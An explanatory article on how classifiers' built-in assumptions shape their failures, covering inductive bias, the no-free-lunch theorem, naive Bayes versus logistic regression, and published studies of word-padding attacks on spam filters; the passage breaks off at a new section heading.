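# How a Classifier's Assumptions Decide Where It Fails: Naive Bayes, Neural Networks and Robustness

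## What a classifier assumes before it sees any data

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels: spam or legitimate for an email, a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned character, benign or malignant for a photograph of a mole. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the presence of a word or the brightness of a pixel. In machine learning, a developer collects correctly labeled examples, called the training set, instead of writing the rule that maps features to labels by hand. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that fits these examples.

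A program that stores every training example with its label fits the training set perfectly but is useless on the next email. Developers therefore hold back some labelled data as a test set and measure accuracy, the share of test inputs that get the right label. A benchmark is a public dataset on which many groups report this figure. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the practice as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. Benchmarks are now the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and a new algorithm is accepted largely because it beats the best existing score. Yet Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, noted that scores had risen steadily for a decade while deployed systems still had trouble with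 robustness and reliability. Part of the explanation is the assumptions built into a classifier before training, which a test score does not reveal.

### Inductive bias

A training set gives the right answers for its own examples, but a learner needs something else to choose answers for every other input. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, called this bias and defined it as any "basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency with the ...", as quoted in a later survey by Gordon and desJardins. The term "inductive bias" appears in an article by Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, who point out that a learning method must make an "inductive leap" when it defines a whole concept from a subset of its examples. A learner without a bias could only repeat its training data, so the word does not imply a fault or a prejudice here.

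For example, suppose each input has two numerical features and the training set has two examples, (1, 3) labeled plus and (−1, −3) labeled minus. A new input, (1, −3), matches the plus example on the first feature and the minus example on the second.

A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example. The new point lies 6 units from (1, 3) and 2 units from (−1, −3), so the rule labels it minus.

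A widest-margin classifier separates the two labels with a straight line that stays as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. With only two examples, that line runs halfway between them, at right angles to the segment that joins them. The features then get weights in the proportion 1 to 3, and the score of an input is its first feature plus three times its second, with positive scores meaning plus. The training examples score 10 and −10. The new point scores 1 − 9 = −8, which again gives minus. (Logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, arrives at the same proportions here if training starts from zero weights, because both examples push the weights in the direction (1, 3).)

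A decision tree tests one feature at a time. Testing whether the first feature is above zero separates the training examples perfectly, and so does the same test on the second feature. But a tree that splits on the first feature predicts plus, while one that splits on the second predicts minus. The data favour neither split, so the software has to choose by some arbitrary rule, such as the order of the columns.

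Naive Bayes treats features as independent once the label is known, and combines their evidence. If it uses only the signs of the two features, the positive first feature supports plus exactly as strongly as the negative second feature supports minus, so the two labels tie.

All four methods classify both training examples correctly, so training accuracy gives no reason to trust one over another. The agreement between the nearest-neighbour rule and the widest-margin line is also weak evidence, since with two examples they draw the same boundary. Both also depend on the units. Recording the second feature in units ten times larger changes the training points to (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3) and the new point to (1, −0.3). The nearest example is now the plus one, at distance 0.6 against 2, and the recomputed line also predicts plus, with a score of 0.91. The tree and naive Bayes give the same answers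 as before. For a method that relies on distance, the choice of units is part of the inductive bias.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that neither these four methods nor any other algorithm can settle such cases from the data alone. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, he proved that for any two algorithms, the number of possible true labellings on which the first does better equals the number on which the second does better.

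The proof is a counting argument, which *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose the training data cover six kinds. The true labels of the other two can fall in four ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case, so its average error is one half. This is true of an algorithm that extrapolates sensibly, one that predicts the opposite of the past pattern, and one that ignores the data.

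In larger problems, even more functions fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number in the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, because the function that returns its input unchanged fits the data. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits, and it gives 9 at 0. Since both functions fit the data, the preference for the first comes from the person guessing.

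Wolpert's theorem also applies to cross-validation, in which a developer compares several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the highest error. Over all possible labellings, the two procedures perform equally well on average, yet no sensible developer would use the second. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) infers that the scientific community shares an undisputed assumption about the world that is very hard to express mathematically. He argues that this assumption justifies contests with hidden test data.

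The theorem does not imply that all learning algorithms are equally good, though people often read it that way. Its average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and nearly all of these have no pattern. In an early reply, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, Rao and colleagues argued that such an average describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert wrote in his 1996 paper that he was not claiming the algorithms were equivalent in practice, and he later described the equal weighting as a tool for proving things. The result holds when an answer is counted as either right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) found that under other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms have an advantage from the start.

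The burden of proof is still disputed. Wolpert holds that anyone who favours an algorithm must argue that it suits the problems at hand, not just that real problems are not uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert himself must justify the uniform weighting. They accept a weaker statement, which needs no averaging: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites, is similar in form. The weaker statement seems safer to rely on, and it still means that each classifier fails in some situations where a rival would succeed. The classifier's inductive bias determines which situations those are.

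How much this hurts in practice depends on how well the bias matches real data, and for neural networks the match is often good. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned rules that provably carried over to new rows. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share a good deal of structure, in that short descriptions can capture them, and that neural networks favour rules that also have short descriptions.

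This explains why one kind of model can serve many tasks, but it does not show that the assumption is gone. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past experience cannot supply the first bias, because working out which biases succeed is also a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They add that "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a language for measuring description length. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* similarly treats the preference for simplicity in modern networks as a substantive assumption about which models are good.

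### The assumptions in common classifiers

An inductive bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias restricts which rules can be considered, while a soft bias allows every rule but prefers some of them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws this distinction using curve fitting. A developer can forbid complicated curves by allowing only low powers of x, or can allow high powers and add a penalty that grows with the power. In Wilson's tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, the penalised flexible curve matched or outperformed both a rigid curve and an unpenalised flexible one.

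Neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers of adjustable weights, can have hard restrictions or soft preferences. A convolutional network has a hard restriction because it applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Each filter covers only neighbouring pixels and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has far fewer fixed constraints. It lets each part of the input draw on every other part and learns how much weight to give each. Wilson describes its bias as a soft preference for solutions that compress well.

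| Classifier | Assumption built in | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Features are independent once the label is known | Several features repeat the same evidence |
| Logistic regression | Each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence, whatever the others are | The label depends on a combination of features |
| Nearest neighbours | Inputs that are close together share a label | Irrelevant features dominate the distance |
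| Decision trees | A short series of questions about single features separates the labels | Many features each carry a little evidence |
| Convolutional networks | Neighbouring pixels belong together, and position does not change a pattern's meaning | The label depends on absolute position |
| Transformers | Few fixed constraints; a soft preference for compressible solutions | A compact rule fits the data but differs from the intended one |

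The entries for the two neural networks are the least certain, because a network's design does not determine what training will produce. Wilson reports that vision transformers can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks, whose built-in restriction holds only approximately after the image is coarsely sampled. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that convolutional networks have largely given way to less constrained designs. These designs leave more to the data and to the soft preferences, which are harder to record in a table.

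### Kinds of failure and how to measure them

Classifiers make different kinds of mistakes, and standard test accuracy measures only ordinary errors, which are mistakes on inputs from the same source as the training data. Such inputs include blurred photographs and emails that would puzzle a person too. A held-out test set estimates the rate of ordinary errors well if it is large enough and nobody has tuned the model to it.

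Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In the two-point example, suppose that the features always have the same sign in the original source, and that this sign is the label. All four methods would then have perfect accuracy on a test set of any size from that source. If the source later changes to include inputs like (1, −3), the methods no longer all give the same label.

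AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives an example of an error that more data of the same kind would not fix. Someone logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. Near the logged points, the curve is a fair approximation, and denser logging improves it. Far from them, the curve keeps falling forever, while the person's real energy level goes up and down. A method that can only extend straight lines will never match a repeating pattern outside its data.

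An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model misclassifies it but a person would still label it correctly. What attackers can achieve depends on what they know and what they can change, and the attack taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both. Any measurement of robustness therefore needs a stated limit on the alteration. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst alteration within that limit. In symbols, an input x with true label y counts as correct for a classifier f only if f(x + δ) = y for every alteration δ of size ε or less.

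The two training points show how far robust accuracy can diverge from ordinary accuracy. Suppose an attacker can move each point by up to 2 units. The widest-margin line is about 3.2 units from each point, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Two decision trees with the same training data and the same ordinary accuracy can differ in robust accuracy. A tree that splits on the first feature has its boundary only 1 unit from each point, so its robust accuracy is zero, while a tree that splits on the second feature has its boundary 3 units away and scores 100%.

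Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of inputs where the model does worst. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the task, and the worst subgroup is usually one where a shortcut points to the wrong label. For example, a spam filter might rely on whether a message contains a link. In a test set of 1,000 messages, it might correctly classify 98% of the 950 that follow the usual pattern but only 20% of the other 50, which are legitimate messages with links. Its overall accuracy would be 94.1%, and its worst-group accuracy would be 20%. To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first identify legitimate messages with links as a group and mark them in the test set.

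Goldblum and colleagues explicitly distinguish the failures described by the no-free-lunch theorem from failures under distribution shift and adversarial attack. The theorem concerns whole learning problems on which an algorithm generalises poorly. A classifier can suit its problem, score well on a held-out test set, and still fail on particular inputs missing from that set.

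## How naive Bayes reaches a decision, and how logistic regression differs

Naive Bayes and logistic regression both label an input by adding up one amount of evidence for each feature. Naive Bayes calculates each amount separately, by counting, while logistic regression adjusts all the amounts together until their sum predicts the training labels well. The two methods therefore respond differently to features that repeat each other and need different amounts of training data.

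### The naive Bayes rule

Suppose a filter has to decide whether an email is spam. Its input x consists of n features x₁, …, xₙ, and each feature is 1 if a particular word appears in the message and 0 if it does not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of spam for this input:

P(spam | x) = P(spam) × P(x | spam) / P(x)

P(spam) is the prior, meaning the share of all mail that is spam. P(x | spam) is the likelihood, or how often a spam message has exactly this combination of words. P(x) is the same for both labels, so it cancels when we divide the formula for spam by the one for legitimate mail. The result is the odds of spam:

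P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | legit)]

This formula is exact, but nobody can measure the likelihoods in it. Thirty words have about a billion possible combinations, and no mailbox holds enough messages to show how often each one occurs. Naive Bayes gets around this with its independence assumption, which turns the likelihood into a product of simple terms:

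P(x | spam) = P(x₁ | spam) × P(x₂ | spam) × … × P(xₙ | spam)

The filter now needs only 30 probabilities per label, and it can estimate each one by counting, for example by finding the share of spam messages that contain "prize". (A word that never occurs in the legitimate training mail would get a probability of zero and wipe out all the other evidence in the product, so developers usually add a small number to every count.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-odds:

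log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one feature. A positive term favours spam and a negative term favours legitimate mail, and the filter labels the message as spam if the total is above zero.

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which means it models how inputs with each label look, P(x | y), and picks the label that best explains the input. A developer could use it to generate artificial spam by including each word at random with the frequency it has in real spam. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, models only the label given the input, P(y | x), so it cannot generate messages. Generative classifiers built from deep neural networks do not need the independence assumption that naive Bayes makes.

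### Double counting

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Out of 1,000 spam messages, 200 contain "winner" and 200 contain "prize". Out of 1,000 legitimate messages, 10 contain "winner" and 10 contain "prize". Each word is therefore 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail. For a message with both words, the filter computes odds of 20 × 20 = 400 to 1 that it is spam, a probability of 99.75%. In natural logarithms, each word adds 3.0 to the log-odds, for a total of 6.0.

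This answer would be correct if the words were independent within each label. But suppose they always occur together, because senders only use them in the phrase "prize winner". Then the same 200 spam messages and the same 10 legitimate messages contain both words, so the true odds of spam are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95.2%. The filter counts the same evidence twice, because "prize" adds no information when "winner" is already known to be in the message.

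The label is still correct here, but the filter is overconfident. Odds of 400 to 1 imply that one in 401 such messages is legitimate, when one in 21 actually is. If the filter deletes everything above 99% and moves less certain cases to a junk folder, it will delete legitimate messages that should have gone to the junk folder. The error grows quickly as more words repeat the same evidence. Ten words that always occur together, each 20 times more likely in spam, would give odds of about 10 trillion to 1, while the true odds would remain 20 to 1.

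Double counting can also change the label when other evidence points the opposite way. Suppose the message also contains "invoice", which is 50 times likelier in legitimate mail and independent of the other two words. The true odds are 20 to 50, so the message is more likely to be legitimate. Naive Bayes computes 400 to 50 and labels it spam. (Spammers can exploit the same addition in the other direction, by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail.)

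### What a sum of evidence cannot represent

A filter whose features record only which words appear ignores word order. "Pay the invoice, don't cancel the order" and "Cancel the order, don't pay the invoice" contain the same words, so they get the same score. A developer could add features for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "don't pay", but these overlap with the single words and create more opportunities for double counting.

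Another limit concerns labels that depend on a combination of features. The standard example is exclusive or, where the label is positive if exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a company checks whether a message carries a colleague's name and whether it came from the company's own servers. Messages with both features are ordinary internal mail, and those with neither are ordinary outside mail. A colleague's name on a message from outside suggests an impostor, and a stranger's name on a message from inside suggests an intruder.

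If all four kinds are equally common, feature A is present in half of the unwanted messages and half of the wanted ones, so its evidence is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The same is true of feature B. Naive Bayes therefore gives every message a total of zero, which favors neither label.

Choosing different weights would not help. Let the score be a constant c, plus a if feature A is present and b if feature B is present, with a positive score meaning unwanted. The two kinds of wanted mail require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0. The two kinds of unwanted mail require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. These cannot both be true, so no classifier that adds up separate evidence from each feature can solve the problem. This includes logistic regression and versions of naive Bayes for numerical features, where the evidence from a feature can follow a curve but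 the total is still a sum with one term per feature.

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested this case with two relevant features and six irrelevant ones. After training on 128 examples, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 46.1%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The software then merged two features into one, with a value for each combination. It chose the pair that most improved accuracy on held-back training examples, and naive Bayes's accuracy rose to 100%. This repair works if the software can find the right pair, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and a label may depend on three or more words at once.

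### Why the labels can be right when the probabilities are wrong

Real features are rarely independent, yet naive Bayes often classifies well. Domingos and Pazzani explain this by noting that accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose the true probability of a label is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99. The estimate is very poor, but the classifier still picks the more probable label, which is the best possible choice for that input. With two labels, a wrong estimate causes a wrong decision only if it falls on the opposite side of 0.5 from the true probability.

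They worked this out for a duplicated feature like the one in the spam example. Let feature B be an exact copy of A, let C be independent of both, and let the two labels, plus and minus, be equally common. Let p be the probability of plus given only A, and q the probability of plus given only C. The correct rule is to choose plus when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts A twice and chooses plus when q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). If p is 0.7, the correct threshold for q is 0.30 and the naive Bayes threshold is about 0.16, so the two rules disagree only when q lies between these values. Integrating over all values of p and q shows that they disagree on just under 10% of the pairs. The message with "invoice" is one of those cases, because the evidence for the two labels is close enough that counting the duplicated feature twice changes the decision.

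Naive Bayes can also label some combinations of features correctly every time. Suppose the label is plus only when two features are both present, and all four inputs are equally common. Each feature is present in every plus example and in one third of the minus examples. For an input with both features, the plus score is 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4, and the minus score is 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/12. Naive Bayes picks plus and gives it a probability of 75%, although plus is certain. For any other input the plus score is zero, so it picks minus. All four labels are correct, and violating the independence assumption here only makes the classifier underconfident. Domingos and Pazzani proved that the labels remain correct for any number of features joined by "and" or any number joined by "or".

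They also proved a more general result. Across every possible combination of the true probability and the two naive Bayes scores, the classifier makes the best decision in half of the total volume, but its probabilities are exactly right in only a vanishingly small part of it. Good decisions therefore do not require good probabilities. However, a coin toss would also be right half the time, and experiments are needed to determine whether real problems fall in the favourable half.

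Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three more flexible methods on 28 public datasets. It was more accurate than a decision-tree learner on 19 datasets and less accurate on 9. The corresponding counts were 16 and 11 against a nearest-neighbour method, and 20 and 8 against a program that learns if-then rules. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, while the other three scored between 76.2% and 77.6%. Many of the datasets had strongly dependent features, but the average degree of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how its accuracy compared with another method's. Naive Bayes was clearly worse on some datasets, such as one of chess endgames, where it reached 88.0% and the decision tree reached 99.2%.

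Dependence between features is a poor guide to where naive Bayes will fail. In one artificial problem with six features, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 92.8%. Merging the two most dependent features reduced it to 90.1%, whereas merging the two least dependent ones raised it to 96.9%. Naive Bayes struggled with that problem mainly because the label depended on combinations of features, and merging the most dependent pair did not address this.

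The explanation only covers decisions that depend on which label is more probable, so it doesn't apply when someone deletes mail above a 99% spam probability, ranks patients by risk, or weighs a false alarm differently from a missed case.

### How logistic regression fits its weights

Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum:

log-odds of spam = θ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here θ is a constant and βᵢ is the weight of feature i. A naive Bayes filter with yes-or-no features also has this form. Each word's weight is the evidence from its presence minus the evidence from its absence, and the constant includes the prior and the evidence from the absence of every word.

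The methods differ in how they set these numbers. Naive Bayes computes each weight from the counts for one word, without looking at the others. Logistic regression searches for the constant and the weights that together give the highest probability to the correct training labels. At the best fit, the average predicted probability of spam among the training messages that contain a given word equals the share of those messages that are spam. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which makes this only approximately true. In the example, 200 of the 210 messages with "winner" are spam, so without the penalty their average prediction must be 95.2%. The 99.75% from naive Bayes would not satisfy this condition.

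The weights can be calculated from the counts. Among the messages with neither word, 800 are spam and 990 are legitimate, so the constant is log (800 / 990) = −0.21. For messages with both words, the constant and the two weights must total log 20 = 3.00, so the weights of "winner" and "prize" must add up to 3.21. Naive Bayes gives 3.21 to each word, because that would be the correct weight for either word if the other were not in the model.

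| Words in the message | True odds of spam | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" and "prize" | 20 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Neither word | 0.81 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.81 to 1 |
| "winner" only | No such messages in the data | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 if the words share the weight equally |

The last row shows a limit of joint fitting. The training data determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. If training starts from zero, each word gets a weight of 1.6, because the two words have identical values in every message. Another procedure might give all 3.21 to "winner" and none to "prize". Both versions make the same predictions whenever the words occur together, so no test set from that source can distinguish them. If senders later start using "winner" alone, one version gives odds of 4 to 1 and the other gives 20 to 1. Logistic regression removes the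 double counting on familiar data, but its predictions after this distribution shift still depend on the training procedure.

Joint fitting also helps with some rules that a weighted sum can represent but naive Bayes misses. Suppose there are 25 yes-or-no features and the label is plus when at least 8 of them are present. A weighted sum represents this rule exactly if each feature has a weight of one and the threshold is just below 8. Domingos and Pazzani showed that naive Bayes, trained on every possible input, wrongly assigns plus to inputs with 6 or 7 features present. They could correct such errors by tuning the constant to maximise accuracy on the training data, which also raised accuracy on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms from 93.9% to 96.2%. Logistic regression adjusts the constant and the weights together during training.

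Since the two classifiers share a formula, the distinction between generative and discriminative methods is less sharp than it sounds. In *Using the Naive Bayes as a Discriminative Classifier*, Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2020) rewrote naive Bayes in terms of the probability of the label given each feature alone, so that it no longer needs a model of the inputs. If each of these probabilities follows a logistic curve, the result is exactly logistic regression. They conclude that "generative" and "discriminative" often describe how someone uses a model rather than what kind of model it is. The mistakes in the spam example depend on how the weights are fitted.

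### How much data each method needs

With enough training data, logistic regression has a lower error than naive Bayes, but naive Bayes may get close to its own, higher minimum error with far fewer examples. Ng and Jordan (2001) argued in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that researchers overlooked this advantage on small training sets. Most researchers by then preferred discriminative classifiers such as logistic regression, which predict the label without modeling the inputs. Modeling the inputs seems wasteful when data are plentiful and the only goal is to predict the label, and Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, had advised against solving a more general problem as an intermediate step.

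With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best possible linear rule, provided that training minimises the number of errors. Naive Bayes cannot do better, because its rule is also linear in this setting. Long, Servedio and Simon (2007), in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails*, went further and constructed a learning problem that a discriminative algorithm can solve but no generative algorithm can. They define a generative algorithm as one that estimates a separate probability model for each label.

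The claim about small training sets depends on how quickly the estimates become accurate. Naive Bayes with n yes-or-no features and two labels has to estimate 2n feature probabilities, each by counting. With m examples per label, the chance that a particular estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m), so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). The number of examples this bound requires therefore grows only logarithmically with n. For all the estimates to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, it requires about 2,260 examples per label for 1,000 features and about 3,640 for a million.

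Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate labels, because small errors in n terms can add up to a large error in the sum. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that a fixed share of the features carries information about the label. The total evidence then tends to grow in proportion to n, as the accumulated error can, so the error rarely changes the sign of the total. Their argument also requires that the total not vary too much between inputs, which holds if the features are independent within each label and can hold if they are mildly dependent. The argument does not apply if, for example, only five of a million features matter.

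The number of examples logistic regression needs grows in proportion to n. A linear rule with n weights and a constant can usually fit any labelling of n + 1 points, even a random one, so a perfect fit to that few examples is no evidence that the rule will work on new ones. Ng and Jordan use a standard theorem to show that on the order of n examples are enough, and they note that in the worst case that many are also necessary.

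Together, the two results predict that naive Bayes will be more accurate on small training sets, and that logistic regression will catch up and overtake it as the data grow. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public datasets, eight with numerical features and seven with categorical ones, and averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They report that the results matched the theory surprisingly well. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which they attribute mostly to the datasets being too small.

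Domingos and Pazzani had seen a similar pattern when they compared naive Bayes with decision-tree software. They generated artificial problems with 16 to 64 features and labeled the examples using sets of rules, which suited the tree software much better. With unlimited data, naive Bayes would still have misclassified 30–35% of inputs, and the tree software none. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 training examples, because its few simple estimates changed less from one training sample to the next.

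### Later tests of the two regimes

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted exceptions in six of the 15 datasets in the 2001 experiments, more than "a few cases" might suggest. Two were among the eight numerical datasets and four among the seven categorical ones. When they repeated the experiments, they observed the two regimes on all eight numerical datasets but only three of the categorical ones. They also tested 16 artificial datasets. When the data satisfied the generative classifier's assumptions, it was the best at every training size they tried. When the data strongly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was usually better, and they found no convincing sign that the generative classifier reached its limit sooner.

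These results show that the two regimes do not always appear, but they are a weaker test of the log n argument. The artificial datasets had only two features, and the difference between log n and n matters when n is large. In the repeated experiments, Xue and Titterington plotted only training sets with more examples than predictor variables, because logistic regression could not estimate all its weights reliably from fewer examples. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the range where naive Bayes should have its greatest advantage.

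Their more serious objection is to the comparison itself, because naive Bayes differs from logistic regression in two ways. It models the inputs, and it assumes independence. An advantage on small training sets could come from either. To separate the two, Xue and Titterington added a generative classifier that also estimates the correlations between numerical features. It did worse than the version that assumes independence on small training sets and better on large ones. The independence assumption therefore accounts for part of the advantage on small sets, since it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. But the classifier with correlations also beat logistic regression on small training sets, which suggests that modelling the inputs helps too. Xue and Titterington warn against extending results about naive Bayes to all generative classifiers. They think there is no general criterion for choosing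 between the two approaches, and that the choice depends on whether a developer trusts a model of the inputs more than a model of the label.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory from two labels to any fixed number. They again found that the number of training examples needed to approach a classifier's best accuracy grows with log n for naive Bayes and with n for logistic regression, where n is the number of features. The original proof unrealistically assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of training errors. In practice it minimises the logistic loss, a smoother quantity, and the new proof covers this case. The new proof assumes that a weighted sum of the features can predict the labels almost as well as any other rule could.

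Zheng and colleagues then tested both classifiers on features from seven large image models, using two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. They kept each image model fixed and trained only a final classifier on its outputs. Naive Bayes approached its limiting error rate faster in every setting, but it was more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of them. Learning faster doesn't make naive Bayes more accurate if logistic regression's error is already below that limit. The early advantage appeared mainly with image models trained on labels or captions, and less often with those trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that training with labels or captions produces features that differ more clearly between categories.

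## Why a classifier that adds up evidence is easy to fool

When a classifier adds up evidence, evidence for one label can cancel evidence for the other. This is useful for ambiguous messages, such as an invoice that mentions a prize. It also lets a sender get spam past a filter by adding unrelated text typical of legitimate mail, without changing the offer.

### The argument in steps

Naive Bayes gave the message with "winner" and "prize" odds of 400 to 1 in favour of spam. Suppose the sender adds three words that are each ten times more likely to appear in legitimate mail than in spam. Each word divides the odds by ten, so they fall to 40, then 4, then 0.4. In natural logarithms, the score drops from 6.0 to −0.9, and the filter delivers the message.

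A person would still call the message spam, because the offer is still there. People follow a rule closer to "spam if it contains an unwanted offer anywhere", so adding polite text doesn't change their answer. The classifier's rule agrees with this one on ordinary mail, since people who send fake prizes rarely write about meeting agendas, but the two disagree once a sender has a reason to put both in one message.

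The same thing can happen to any classifier whose score is a sum of separate contributions, if some features push the score towards the harmless label and an attacker can add enough of them without spoiling the input for its purpose. If the original score is S and the added features lower it by a₁, a₂, and so on, the label changes as soon as a₁ + a₂ + … is greater than S. Strong evidence of spam makes S larger, which only means that the attacker has to add more features.

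This attack works even if the weights in the example are exactly right for the mail the filter learned from, where those three words really are good evidence of a legitimate message. Correcting the double counting makes the attack easier. Logistic regression gives the original message its true odds of being spam, 20 to 1, and if the added words carry the same weight as before, two of them are enough to lower the odds to 0.2 to 1. Naive Bayes takes three because it overstated the evidence of spam.

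### Attacks on early spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game in which a spammer's score falls with each change to a message and rises when the message gets through. They tested naive Bayes on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, it missed 408.

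Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages an ideal spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Under the word-adding attack, it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. In a longer word-adding contest, in which both sides kept adapting, play never stabilized. Words that spammers overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them, and the words then began to count as signs of legitimate mail again.

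The simulation assumed a spammer who knew every parameter of the filter and an improved filter designed for that spammer's strategy. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic and measured what a less informed spammer could do. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users, with just under 290,000 features, and tested both filters on 10,000 later messages sent to different users. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabeling messages. At that setting, logistic regression let through 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

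They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative weight | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| Average negative weight | −0.024 | −0.023 |
| Added words needed, with no access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
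| Added words needed, after 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Added words needed, after 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

A spammer without access to the filter had to guess which words would help. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. The most common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, although the best source of such words differed between the filters. With a list drawn from news articles, it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against logistic regression.

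Logistic regression was the more accurate filter, but a spammer who could send it test messages needed only about a third as many added words to get past it as to get past the other filter. Its most extreme weights were much larger, and the test messages let the spammer find the words that carried them. A spammer who could only guess did about equally well against either filter, because the average negative weight was almost the same in both. A developer who compared the two on held-out mail would have chosen logistic regression without seeing this weakness.

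Double counting is one likely reason naive Bayes was harder to defeat than logistic regression. It raises the spam scores of naive Bayes, so any single word is a smaller share of the total. Lowd and Meek tried to shrink the extreme weights in logistic regression with a stronger penalty during training. Attackers then needed 60–100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

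Retraining helped more. In a separate test, Lowd and Meek padded spam with up to 100 words drawn from lists of 1,000. This cut blocked spam by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After Lowd and Meek added padded messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, they tested the retrained filters on the same word lists. They say they "assume (and hope!)" developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

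*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists later additive attacks, in which attackers inserted harmless content into PDF files, Android apps and fraudulent web pages. In one case, the added content lowered a malicious-PDF detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

### Many small changes at once

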